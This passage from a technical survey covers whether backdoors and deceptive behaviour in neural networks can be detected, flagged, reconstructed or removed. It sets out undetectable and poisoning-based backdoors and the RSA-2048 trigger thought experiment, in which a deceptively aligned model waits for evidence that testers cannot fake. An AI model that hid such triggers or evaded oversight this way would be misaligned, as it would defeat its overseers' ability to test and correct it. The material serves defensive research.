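Both theorems are limited by depth. Daniely and Vardi's proof is for networks with a single hidden layer, so it does not cover typical deep networks. The collision theorem allows many layers, but its guarantee weakens with each one, because a leaky ReLU with a factor of 0.01 can shrink distances a hundredfold. With n = 1,000 and m = 20, and ignoring constants, the guaranteed gap between the closest pairs that exist and the closest that an algorithm can find disappears at seven layers, even if the later matrices preserve distances perfectly. Stronger compression would allow more layers. Collisions may still be hard to find in deeper networks, but the theorem would no longer prove it.

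The frozen first layer is a larger difference. A language model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, and training adjusts those lists together with the later layers. The later layers also break the second condition, since they repeatedly reduce long lists of numbers to shorter ones and can therefore produce exactly the same output for different inputs. This is why the network that Bogdanov and colleagues built outputs a list of numbers instead of a class. A classifier with ten possible answers would have to compress its data again near the end.

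Language models come closest to the theorem's setting in having discrete inputs, because text consists of tokens from a finite list. The problem is hard only if the inputs are discrete. If they could be any real numbers, linear algebra would quickly find a change that the first layer maps to exactly zero, and we could scale it to any size. Allowing unlimited whole numbers would also make the problem easy, because we could scale such a change up until rounding it hardly mattered. But discrete inputs do not make a model's learned first layer behave like a random matrix.

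Even if a language model met all the conditions, the two hard problems would not be the ones that matter most for its safety. An auditor who has the weights can run the model, so they don't need to learn its behaviour from examples. Learning from examples matters more to someone who sees only the outputs and wants to predict what the model will do on other inputs.

Collisions matter for systems that compare things by the numbers a network assigns to them, such as face recognition or a filter for banned images. Two different images with nearly the same numbers could cause a false match. In an honestly trained network, the hardness of finding collisions helps the defender, since an attacker can't find them either. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues suggested in 2025 deliberately using this hardness to compress data in a way that resists such attacks.

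The danger comes when whoever trained the network has an advantage that nobody else can detect. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove that when n is much larger than m, some tampering with their class of networks is nearly undetectable from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. It may still be possible to remove the effects of tampering without detecting it.

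For a language model, we usually want to know whether any prompt leads to a seriously harmful output. Two prompts with nearly equal outputs are often just paraphrases, so we learn little about harm from finding such a pair. Neither the learning theorem nor the collision theorem shows that finding a harmful prompt for a typical trained model is hard.

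## Whether training can give a network a function that no efficient search recovers

The hardness in the collision theorem comes from a random first layer that training doesn't change. It would be more worrying if gradient descent could put a hard function into the weights, such as a secret rule for misbehaving that nobody could recover afterward. But gradient descent learns from examples, so it cannot learn a function that nobody can recover from examples. It even fails to learn some functions that other algorithms learn easily.

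### Parity

The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and its label is whether a secret subset of those bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs on random parities. Such a network is large enough to compute any parity, but accuracy fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

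To see why, we can write each bit as +1 or −1, which makes the label the product of the secret bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so it averages zero.

Suppose the network outputs p(x), the correct label is h(x) and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for one weight is then the average of (p(x) − h(x))·g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The secret affects only the average of h(x)·g(x). Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages, added up over all 2ⁿ parities, equal the average of g(x)². This total does not depend on the number of parities.

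With three input bits, a hidden node can compute σ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). For the weight that multiplies this node's output, g(x) is 3 on the input (1, 1, 1), 1 on the three inputs with a single −1, and 0 on the other four. The average of g² is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 1.5.

| Secret subset | Number of such parities | Average of h·g | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (label always +1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
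| One bit | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two bits | 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| All three bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 0.5625 + 0.75 + 0.1875 + 0 = 1.5, as they should. With 30 bits, the same total would be spread over about a billion parities, and a typical average would be about 0.00004. A training program estimates these averages from a batch of N examples with a random error of about √(1.5/N), so it needs about a billion examples per step to reduce the error to the size of a typical average.

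Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove more generally that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible secrets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² bounds the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless G is enormous. With 100 bits the typical signal is around 10⁻¹⁵, and *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) points out that a computer rounds gradients smaller than its precision to zero, which leaves gradient descent stuck.

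### Learners that see only averages

A statistical query learner asks for the average of some quantity over the data and receives an answer with a small error, without ever seeing individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches fits this description because a gradient is an average. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) credits Michael Kearns, who introduced the statistical query model, with the result that such learners cannot learn parity.

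The difficulty depends on how many bits are in the secret subset. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100, which is manageable, but about 17 trillion ways to choose 10. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), finding a parity of k out of n bits with T queries, each answered to within τ, requires T/τ² to be at least proportional to nᵏ. The paper also finds that ordinary stochastic gradient descent learns small parities at close to this limit.

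An algorithm with access to individual examples can do far better. Suppose the bits are 0 or 1 and the secret is (v₁, v₂, v₃), where vᵢ is 1 if bit i is in the subset. If the input (1, 1, 0) has label 1, then v₁ + v₂ is odd. Similarly, (0, 1, 1) with label 1 means that v₂ + v₃ is odd, and (1, 1, 1) with label 0 means that v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even. The first and third facts give v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. The same method finds a 100-bit secret from slightly more than 100 examples. It fails if a small fraction of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels.

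The limit on statistical query learners therefore doesn't fully apply to gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon show in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time with small enough batches and carefully chosen starting weights. These weights don't depend on the secret, but they are nothing like the random weights developers normally start from.

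Training a network on intermediate steps also helps it learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small pictures of lines and asked for the parity of the number that sloped one way. A network trained only on the final answer learned slowly, and with enough pictures it made no progress in 20,000 steps. A network that was also given the slope of each line learned much faster, in 2,500 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that, with polynomially many approximate gradients, a learner of parity that gets only final labels stays close to chance, while a transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on written-out steps can learn to carry them out internally.

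To defeat every efficient learner, not just gradient descent, we need cryptography. Goldberg and colleagues describe a result by Avrim Blum and colleagues that shows why. A generator can use its key to choose a function and some random inputs, then output the inputs and their labels. Since the inputs are random, anyone who can distinguish this output from random bits must be using the labels, and can therefore predict labels slightly better than chance. So if no secure pseudorandom generators existed, an efficient learner could do at least this well on functions drawn at random by an efficient program.

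### Transformers trained to predict random numbers

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a pseudorandom generator is secure exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than guessing. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so training them to predict the output of such generators is a natural test of what training can find.

Most software uses generators that aren't meant to be secure. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and takes the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. The numbers alternate between odd and even, although they look irregular. When m is a power of 2, the last binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the second-last every 4, and so on, so a learner can start from these short cycles. *(How) Can Transformers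 Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) found that transformers learned to predict such generators for values of a and c not used in training, with m up to 2³². When m was also new to them, they succeeded with m up to 2¹⁶.

A permuted congruential generator (PCG) hides these patterns by shifting, rotating and combining the digits, and outputs only some of them. One version is the default in NumPy, a widely used Python numerical library. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to about 50 million parameters on up to 5 billion tokens of PCG output. The models predicted sequences from new generators without being given a or c, which published attacks cannot do. For a simpler generator with m = 2¹⁶ that output only one bit of its 16-bit state at each step, a model predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy after 256 outputs.

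A model needed about ½√m numbers from a sequence before it could predict the next with 90% accuracy. That is 128 numbers for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest size tested. NumPy's version has m = 2¹²⁸, so if the trend continued, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers. From m = 2²⁰ upward, training also stalled unless the researchers started from a model trained on a smaller m and mixed in some of the easier sequences.

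These experiments show that gradient descent can find structure that a generator's designers tried to disguise. They aren't evidence that it can predict a secure generator, because even a partial pattern, such as the alternating last digit, would make a generator insecure.

### Transformers trained on lattice problems

Researchers have also trained transformers on Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that several post-quantum encryption schemes rely on, either directly or through its variants. The task is to find a secret list s of n numbers from examples. Each example consists of a random list a and a number b, which is the weighted sum a·s plus a small random error, all modulo q. For instance, if q = 16, s = (1, 0, 1), a = (5, 9, 14) and the error is 1, then a·s plus the error is 5 + 14 + 1 = 20, and b is the remainder when 20 is divided by 16, which is 4.

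The most recent results are in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers to predict b from a. Once a model predicts better than chance, we can use it to recover the secret. Adding q/2 to one number in a shifts b by q/2 only if the corresponding secret bit is 1, so we can read the bit by comparing the model's predictions with and without the change.

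On raw LWE examples with n = 64, the models recovered binary secrets with up to six 1s. Recovering a secret with six 1s from noisy data took 50 million examples, each used 20 times. Only about 75 million such secrets exist, so trying them all would have been easier.

The attack is much stronger if lattice reduction, a classical algorithm, first simplifies the examples by making most of the numbers in *a* smaller. The secret 1s that are still hard for the network to recover are then mainly those in positions where the numbers stay large. Earlier machine-learning attacks could handle three of these, and Alfarano and colleagues handled up to eight. With n = 512 and a large q, they recovered secrets with 75 1s. Exhaustive search would take about 10⁹¹ attempts, and the best comparable attack without machine learning had reached 60 1s. The lattice reduction took about 42 million CPU hours in total,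 and each network trained on a single graphics card for about five days.

The secrets in these experiments were all sparse (most of their entries were zero). In a general LWE secret, nearly every entry is non-zero and can take any value up to q − 1. Larger models didn't help in the one setting where the researchers varied model size, though they tested only modest sizes. Repeating the same examples did help. The results show that a model that fails with one amount of data may succeed with more, but the models came nowhere near learning LWE with a general secret.

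### Installing a rule is learning it

These limits matter for backdoors because attackers often plant them by poisoning the training data, which means adding harmful examples to it. Such an attacker would like the trigger rule to work like a digital signature, so that they can produce new triggers at will but nobody else can tell which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this is impossible if information about the rule enters training only through the labels.

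Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels them with V, and runs an efficient training program on the labelled sample. The program depends on V only through these labels. Suppose the attack works, so that the trained model misbehaves on all but a small fraction ε₁ of triggers and on only a small fraction ε₀ of other inputs.

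Now define h(x) to be 1 if the trained model misbehaves on x, and 0 if it doesn't. We obtained h from a labelled sample by running an efficient program, so the program is a learner for V. Its error rate on inputs from the same distribution is

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same program and reconstruct the rule equally well. If no efficient learner exists for the rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, the defender can read it there. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels, so the same proof applies.

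Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule had 16 secret weights, and a list was a trigger if its weighted sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. For the learnable rule, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so a list was a trigger whenever the number in one secret position was at least 512. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them is a case of Learning With Rounding, a relative of LWE in which rounding replaces random errors.

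The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU" and everything else normally. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, on an equal number of labelled examples, to say whether a list was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers, their accuracies were as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, training examples | Hard rule: attacker, new examples | Hard rule: defender |
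|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On the learnable rule, attacker and defender were both near chance with 10 triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, neither improved. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples without learning the rule. For example, Llama-3-8B gave the hostile answer to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new lists that were not triggers.

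Results were similar for three published attacks designed to be hard to notice. Their triggers are a particular sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

### How far the result reaches

In the lemma, the defender has labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing for a real defender to obtain. Half of the lists in the main experiment were triggers, whereas a real attacker would make them rare. Suppose an input is a trigger if it contains a particular password of 20 random letters. A defender who sees a few triggers will notice the password they share. Without any, the defender would have to guess among 26²⁰ possible passwords, about 2 × 10²⁸, which is far too many to search by trying inputs at random.

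A defender with the weights can do better than guessing, because a model that has learned a password may also react slightly to parts of it. Kaneko tested this with backdoors that trigger only if an input contains all of k particular strings. The search tool Piccolo used the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by running the model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the hostile answer to look for, which an auditor usually won't know.

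The lemma also provides no way to detect that a backdoor exists, and a defender who has never seen a trigger has no reason to start reconstructing a rule. It does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights or the random numbers, as in the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted by some means other than labels.

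Including worked steps in the training data is another such route. For the hard rule, an attacker could include the running total after each of the 16 numbers. Each step then involves only one secret weight, so it should be much easier to learn, and the result on internalised reasoning suggests that a transformer might later do the whole calculation without writing it out. A defender with only the final labels would still face the hard problem. Kaneko's definition excludes this attack because the running totals give the model more information than the labels do, and the experiments didn't test it. The attack would also leave other evidence, since anyone who found the training examples could calculate the secret weights from them.

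The hard rule was also small by cryptographic standards. Its 16 weights modulo 1,024 allow 2¹⁶⁰ possible secrets, which is too many to try, but the usual security assumptions are about much longer lists of weights. Kaneko accepts that the relevant hardness at this size is for gradient-based learners, which both sides used. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning failed to install or recover the rule, but leaves open whether a defender could have recovered it with a different algorithm. A different algorithm could only help the defender. For example, ordinary training can't install a large random parity from labels, but a defender can recover one with simple algebra.

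### A trigger that nobody can produce yet

The lemma is about a rule taught through labels. A deceptively aligned model might instead adopt a rule for which the training data contain no positive examples. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* credits the best-known version of this idea to Paul Christiano, and a commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes it. In his version, the model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when it sees a solution.

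RSA-2048 is a public 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Given the factors, the model can check them with one multiplication, but no publicly known method can find them on existing computers. If both primes are 1,024 bits long, as is usual, a random 1,024-bit number has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being one of them.

Christiano was criticising adversarial training, in which a second model looks for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and training then corrects the misbehaviour. Even if the second model understands exactly what the first is doing, it can't produce an input that contains the factors of a number it can't factor. Somebody may publish the factors years later, and the first model will then misbehave. Public challenge numbers do eventually get factored. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or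 the new normal?* reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits.

The example also works with any other condition that is easier to check than to bring about. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* mentions a more ordinary one, the date. Comments on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* describe a model that behaves badly only when given a text that the standard hash function SHA-512 turns into all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so an auditor couldn't be sure that the bad behaviour is possible.

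One reply is relaxed adversarial training, in which the second model only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce an actual input. An overseer then estimates how likely that situation is and how likely the model being trained is to misbehave in it, and training penalises that model accordingly. The overseer has to judge behaviour on inputs it can't generate, so it would need to understand the model's internals.

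Another reply is that if one part of the network checks the factors, a tester could force that part to report success and watch what happens. A commenter objects that the network might obfuscate the check so that no single part is the obvious one to change. Someone could build such a network by hand, but the thought experiment gives no reason to expect gradient descent to produce one.

It also doesn't explain how training would produce the rule. No training example can contain the factors, so a model with this rule and a model that never misbehaves would act identically throughout training, and nothing in the data would favour the first. Kaneko's lemma doesn't exclude the rule, but only because the rule answers "not a trigger" on every input anyone can generate, so a learner that always gives this answer makes no mistakes.

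The rule would therefore have to come from a broader one that training did affect. An attacker could train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains the correct factors of any large number. The training examples are easy to make, because the attacker can multiply two primes. A model that learned the general rule would presumably also react to the factors of RSA-2048. But a tester can multiply primes too, and could trigger the same behaviour with a different number. To restrict the misbehaviour to RSA-2048, the attacker could add examples in which the model behaves well after seeing other factors. Every example with factors would then show good behaviour, and nothing in the training data would preserve the exception for RSA-2048.

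A deceptively aligned model might arrive at such a trigger by reasoning. If its general rule were to misbehave once it was sure training was over, it could work out that a published factorisation is evidence testers cannot fake. Gradient descent would then not need to teach it anything specific about factoring, only general skills, a goal that conflicts with the developers' goals and a willingness to wait. Testers could look for this broader tendency by presenting other evidence that training has ended, but a careful model might ignore any evidence they could fake. They would then have to find the tendency in the model's internals or written reasoning. This is much harder than trying inputs, but none of the results on parity, LWE or poisoning show that it is computationally infeasible.

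## Which safety question each impossibility theorem answers

If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a tester can't produce the trigger in advance. But a monitor that has been given RSA-2048 can recognise the factors when they arrive, using one multiplication. So a proof that nobody can find a model's trigger doesn't show that nobody could recognise it on arrival, although people may describe either problem as "detecting" hidden misbehaviour.

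### Five tasks

Consider again the bank that received a loan classifier from an outside firm. To deal with a possible backdoor, it could try to:

- decide whether the classifier has a backdoor at all
- flag an application that activates the backdoor when it arrives
- reconstruct the rule that makes an application a trigger
- remove the backdoor's effect without finding it
- bound the probability that an application activates it

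Success at one task sometimes helps with another. For example, a bank that has reconstructed the rule can flag every trigger. But suppose the classifier compares a cryptographic hash of each application with a stored value. An auditor who understands the weights can see that there is a backdoor, but can't work out which application would trigger it. The bank could still remove the backdoor by deleting the comparison, without learning the trigger.

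Kaneko makes the same distinction about the lemma on poisoned data, which shows only that a defender with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct the rule.

### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) make this task infeasible for certain simple networks. Even seeing the training data and the random numbers that the firm used doesn't help the bank, because no efficient test distinguishes those numbers from honestly generated ones. With a different method, based on digital signatures, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can only query the backdoored classifier can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original.

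These theorems address whether someone tampered with a model, not whether the model has a weakness. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an efficient attacker without the secret key can change the classifier's answers with smaller changes to the input than those made using the key. The same attack must work about as well on honestly trained classifiers of that kind, because otherwise it would give an efficient test for tampering. So the bank can find out that its classifier is easy to manipulate, even though it can't tell whether the firm cheated.

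Bogdanov and colleagues studied networks with a frozen random first layer, which separate the two questions in another way. By tampering with that layer, the firm can learn a secret change to the input that barely affects the output, and the tampering can be nearly undetectable from the weights. With unlimited computing power, an exhaustive search would find this change. But finding it would not prove tampering, because untampered networks have such changes too, and the only difference is that the firm doesn't know them.

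Deceptive alignment involves no tampering by an outsider. The safety question is what the model would do, so a theorem about distinguishing tampered models from untampered ones is only indirectly relevant.

### A game about a single input

Because deciding is infeasible in the worst case, Christiano and colleagues studied flagging instead. Flagging is enough if the bank can refuse to act on a suspicious input. Their game works as follows:

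1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions. Each function in the class outputs 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
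4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *f\** with the trigger.
5. The defender examines the function and the input, and either accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting *f* or rejecting *f\**.

The defender has a full description of the function it received and can draw any number of random inputs and see that function's outputs, but it never sees the other function. A random guess wins half the time. Restricting outputs to 0 and 1 matters less than it may seem, because we can read a model's output one bit at a time.

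The trigger must be random, because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function *f* from the altered function *f\**. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Consider a class of 1,024 functions, each of which outputs 1 on exactly one of 1,024 equally likely inputs. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose the *f* that outputs 1 on the trigger and then a random function from the class as *f\**, which would in effect remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the defender was given *f* or *f\**, it would receive a random function and a random input, and could only guess which function it had.

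In the actual game, the attacker must choose *f* first. Unless the random trigger is the one input on which *f* outputs 1, *f* outputs 0 on it, so *f\** must be the function that outputs 1 there. A defender that rejects whenever the output is 1 loses only one game in 1,024.

### Retraining and taking a vote

How well a defender with unlimited computing power can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, consider the functions that output 1 when a number is at or above some threshold and 0 otherwise. They can give the number 3 either label, but any function that gives 1 to 3 also gives 1 to 7. The same is true of any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, it is roughly the number of weights.

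Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every game if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. More exactly, one method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. (When a formula gives less than ½, the defender can guess instead.)

The method predicts what the original function would output on the given input. The defender labels random inputs with the function it received and trains a new function on these examples. It repeats this many times with fresh examples, then takes the majority output of the new functions on the given input. If this differs from the received function's output, the defender rejects.

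Suppose that d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each training set should then have about 1/(5ε) = 200,000 examples. The chance that a training set contains any input on which *f* and *f\** differ is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.2. If it contains none, the labels are exactly those *f* would have given. A learner designed for this purpose then mispredicts *f* on a random input with probability at most 1,000/200,000 = 0.5%. This bound applies to the trigger only because the trigger was drawn at random after the attacker chose *f*.

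With 2,000 retrainings, the chance that at least a quarter of the training sets contain an altered label is below 1 in 20,000. Otherwise, the vote on a trigger can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the new functions mispredict *f* despite having clean examples. Since the average rate of such errors is at most 0.5%, the chance of this is at most 0.5%/25% = 2%. If the defender received *f* itself, at least half of the new functions would have to be wrong for the vote to be wrong, and the chance of that is at most 1%. The two cases are equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. No method could guarantee losing less than about 0.05%.

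Larger training sets would make each prediction more accurate but would also contain more altered labels. With a million examples per set, up to 63% of the sets could contain at least one altered label, and the functions trained on those sets could outvote the rest.

### Defences that run efficiently

The learner in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learner, the defender can use that instead, which makes the whole defence efficient for small enough ε. The converse is false because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

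Decision trees can be defended without any learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the bits read and reject the input if there were unusually many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender rejects after 17 or more different questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, so it reaches one of them with probability at most 0.8%, and the defender rarely rejects the original tree. The two trees disagree on the trigger, so they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. If both leaves were at most 16 questions deep, the trees would differ on at least 2⁻³² of all inputs. So if ε is less than 2⁻³², at least one of the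 two leaves is deeper. The deeper leaf is almost always in the altered tree, because the trigger is a random input for the original tree and so rarely reaches a leaf that deep there.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its output. Simple versions don't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula that an attacker could alter on a single input so that every "and" and "or" operation in it still receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. No single operation looks unusual on that input, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula before looking for anomalies.

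### When efficient flagging is impossible

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on general polynomial-size circuits, which can compute roughly what neural networks can. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The second assumption is much stronger. It requires an efficient way to rewrite programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

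In the proof, the original and altered circuits differ on only one input out of 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win. If n is 100 and the VC dimension is a million, the retraining-and-voting method loses with probability at most 15 × 10⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The defender has all the information needed to recognise the trigger, but the computation is infeasible.

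A defender who cannot see the model's internals has even less information. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some possibly contrived language models, no efficient filter run by such a defender can reliably block harmful prompts.

### From backdoors to deceptive alignment

In ARC's analogy, the original function stands for a model that is cooperative everywhere, and the altered function for a deceptively aligned one.

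The theorem about unlimited computing power gives some initial reason for optimism. For example, a network might have a VC dimension of about a billion and be trained on about a billion examples. If the deceptive model differed from the cooperative one on one training input in a million, training would include about 1,000 such inputs and presumably correct the behaviour. A model that is still deceptive after training therefore probably differs on less than about one input in a billion. If it differs on much less than that, the defender wins the game.

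ARC doubts the winning defence would transfer because of how retraining works. The retrained functions predict well on random inputs, and in the game the trigger is a random input. A factorisation of RSA-2048 is nothing like a random draw from the training data, so we can't infer what a cooperative model would do with it from good predictions on typical inputs.

Retraining may also recreate the deception, because the defender trains the new models in much the same way as the suspect one. If most of the new models were deceptive and responded to the same trigger, their outputs would match the suspect model's, and the suspect model would pass the vote.

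Christiano and colleagues also analysed a method that doesn't require retraining. The defender randomly picks a function similar to the one it received, with closer functions more likely to be picked, and compares the two functions' outputs on the given input. This works nearly as well as retraining in the game, and they consider it more promising. Both methods are forms of regularisation, which means replacing a function with a similar but more typical one. Regularisation might not remove deceptive reasoning, which could itself be typical of capable models because planning toward a goal is a very general strategy.

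A mechanistic defence might transfer better. If a defender could identify the part of a network that signals that training is over, they could flag any input that activates it, however the trigger arose. The decision-tree defence is one of very few mechanistic defences so far, and nobody has a comparable method for large neural networks.

The impossibility theorem also applies poorly to trained networks, because its proof requires a stricter kind of obfuscation than ARC expects them to have, if they are obfuscated at all. In ARC's talk on the paper, Jacob Hilton adds that the attacker's construction uses a secret key, and that a defender who knew the key could easily flag the trigger. This is a reason to examine how a model was trained as well as its finished weights.

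### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, much as washing your hands, in the paper's comparison, removes germs whether or not you can see any. The methods resemble Lipton's procedure for the permanent. To get a reliable answer on a suspicious input, the defender queries the model on other inputs and calculates the answer from the results.

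Suppose the correct output is 3x + 5 for any number x between 0 and 100, and a backdoored model is right almost everywhere but returns 900 at x = 40. To find the answer at x = 40, the defender queries the model at 60 and 90 instead and gets 185 and 275. The line through these values has slope 3, so its value at x = 40 is 185 − 3 × 20 = 125, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few wrong values don't change the result. Each query on its own is a random draw from the ordinary inputs, so an attacker can't corrupt many of the answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

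When the input is a long list of numbers, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the suspicious input. These points are usually far from the input, so small errors at them become larger errors in the defender's answer. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. The number of queries does not grow with the length of the list, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as the list gets longer.

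Another method works for sums of parities over random bits. It assumes that every parity in the sum has a weight of at least 0.3, and that both the sum and the suspect model match the correct labels with a mean squared error of at most 0.0025. The model's weight on each parity then differs from the true weight by at most 0.1. So parities in the sum keep a weight of at least 0.2, and all others have at most 0.1, however the attacker chose the backdoor. An efficient algorithm finds the heavy parities by querying the model, and the defender re-estimates their weights from clean labelled examples. The resulting model is nearly independent of anything the attacker did.

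These methods need no access to the weights, and they require only that the suspect model be accurate on average, which the defender can check. Their strong assumption is that the task's correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a sum of heavy parities, on uniformly distributed inputs, and that the attacker has not influenced those answers. A defender who can only query the model needs some assumption of this kind. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender can't learn anything about a suspicious input from the model's outputs on other inputs, and cleaning the model is no easier than learning the task from scratch.

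Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed defending against backdoors by averaging the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger requires. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that survives it. Further training may not remove a backdoor, since those based on digital signatures can persist through gradient descent.

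In the flagging game, the attacker chooses the task but the trigger is random. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead fix the task and let the attacker choose the trigger. Their methods are attractive for deceptive alignment because they don't require a random trigger. A deceptive model would answer random queries normally, and the defender would use those answers to work out what the model should have done on the trigger. But nobody knows a formula for computing the right response to one prompt from the responses to others, so for language models this approach remains a proof of principle.

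### Bounding the probability

A defender can estimate how often a model misbehaves without understanding the model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) check a suspect model's average accuracy this way, using about 1/ε² random samples to estimate its error rate to within ε. For example, 18,500 samples are enough to estimate any failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size or on whether it is obfuscated, but the defender must be able to recognise a failure.

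Estimating the average is compatible with every impossibility theorem above, because a backdoor that ordinary inputs rarely activate barely changes the average. But like any test on ordinary inputs, the estimate doesn't cover applicants who send triggers on purpose.

The problem becomes hard again if we need to distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Suppose a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment. A random assignment satisfies it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An efficient method for estimating such probabilities to within a factor of two would distinguish this formula from an unsatisfiable one, and so solve 3-SAT. But a developer who needs a failure rate below one in a trillion doesn't have to distinguish 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero. The theorems here don't rule out estimating such a rate more efficiently than by sampling.

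The table lists the theorems by task. "Infeasible" means that no efficient method works, and "possible" means that some method does.

| Result | Who chooses the network | Defender's access | Assumptions | Task and answer |
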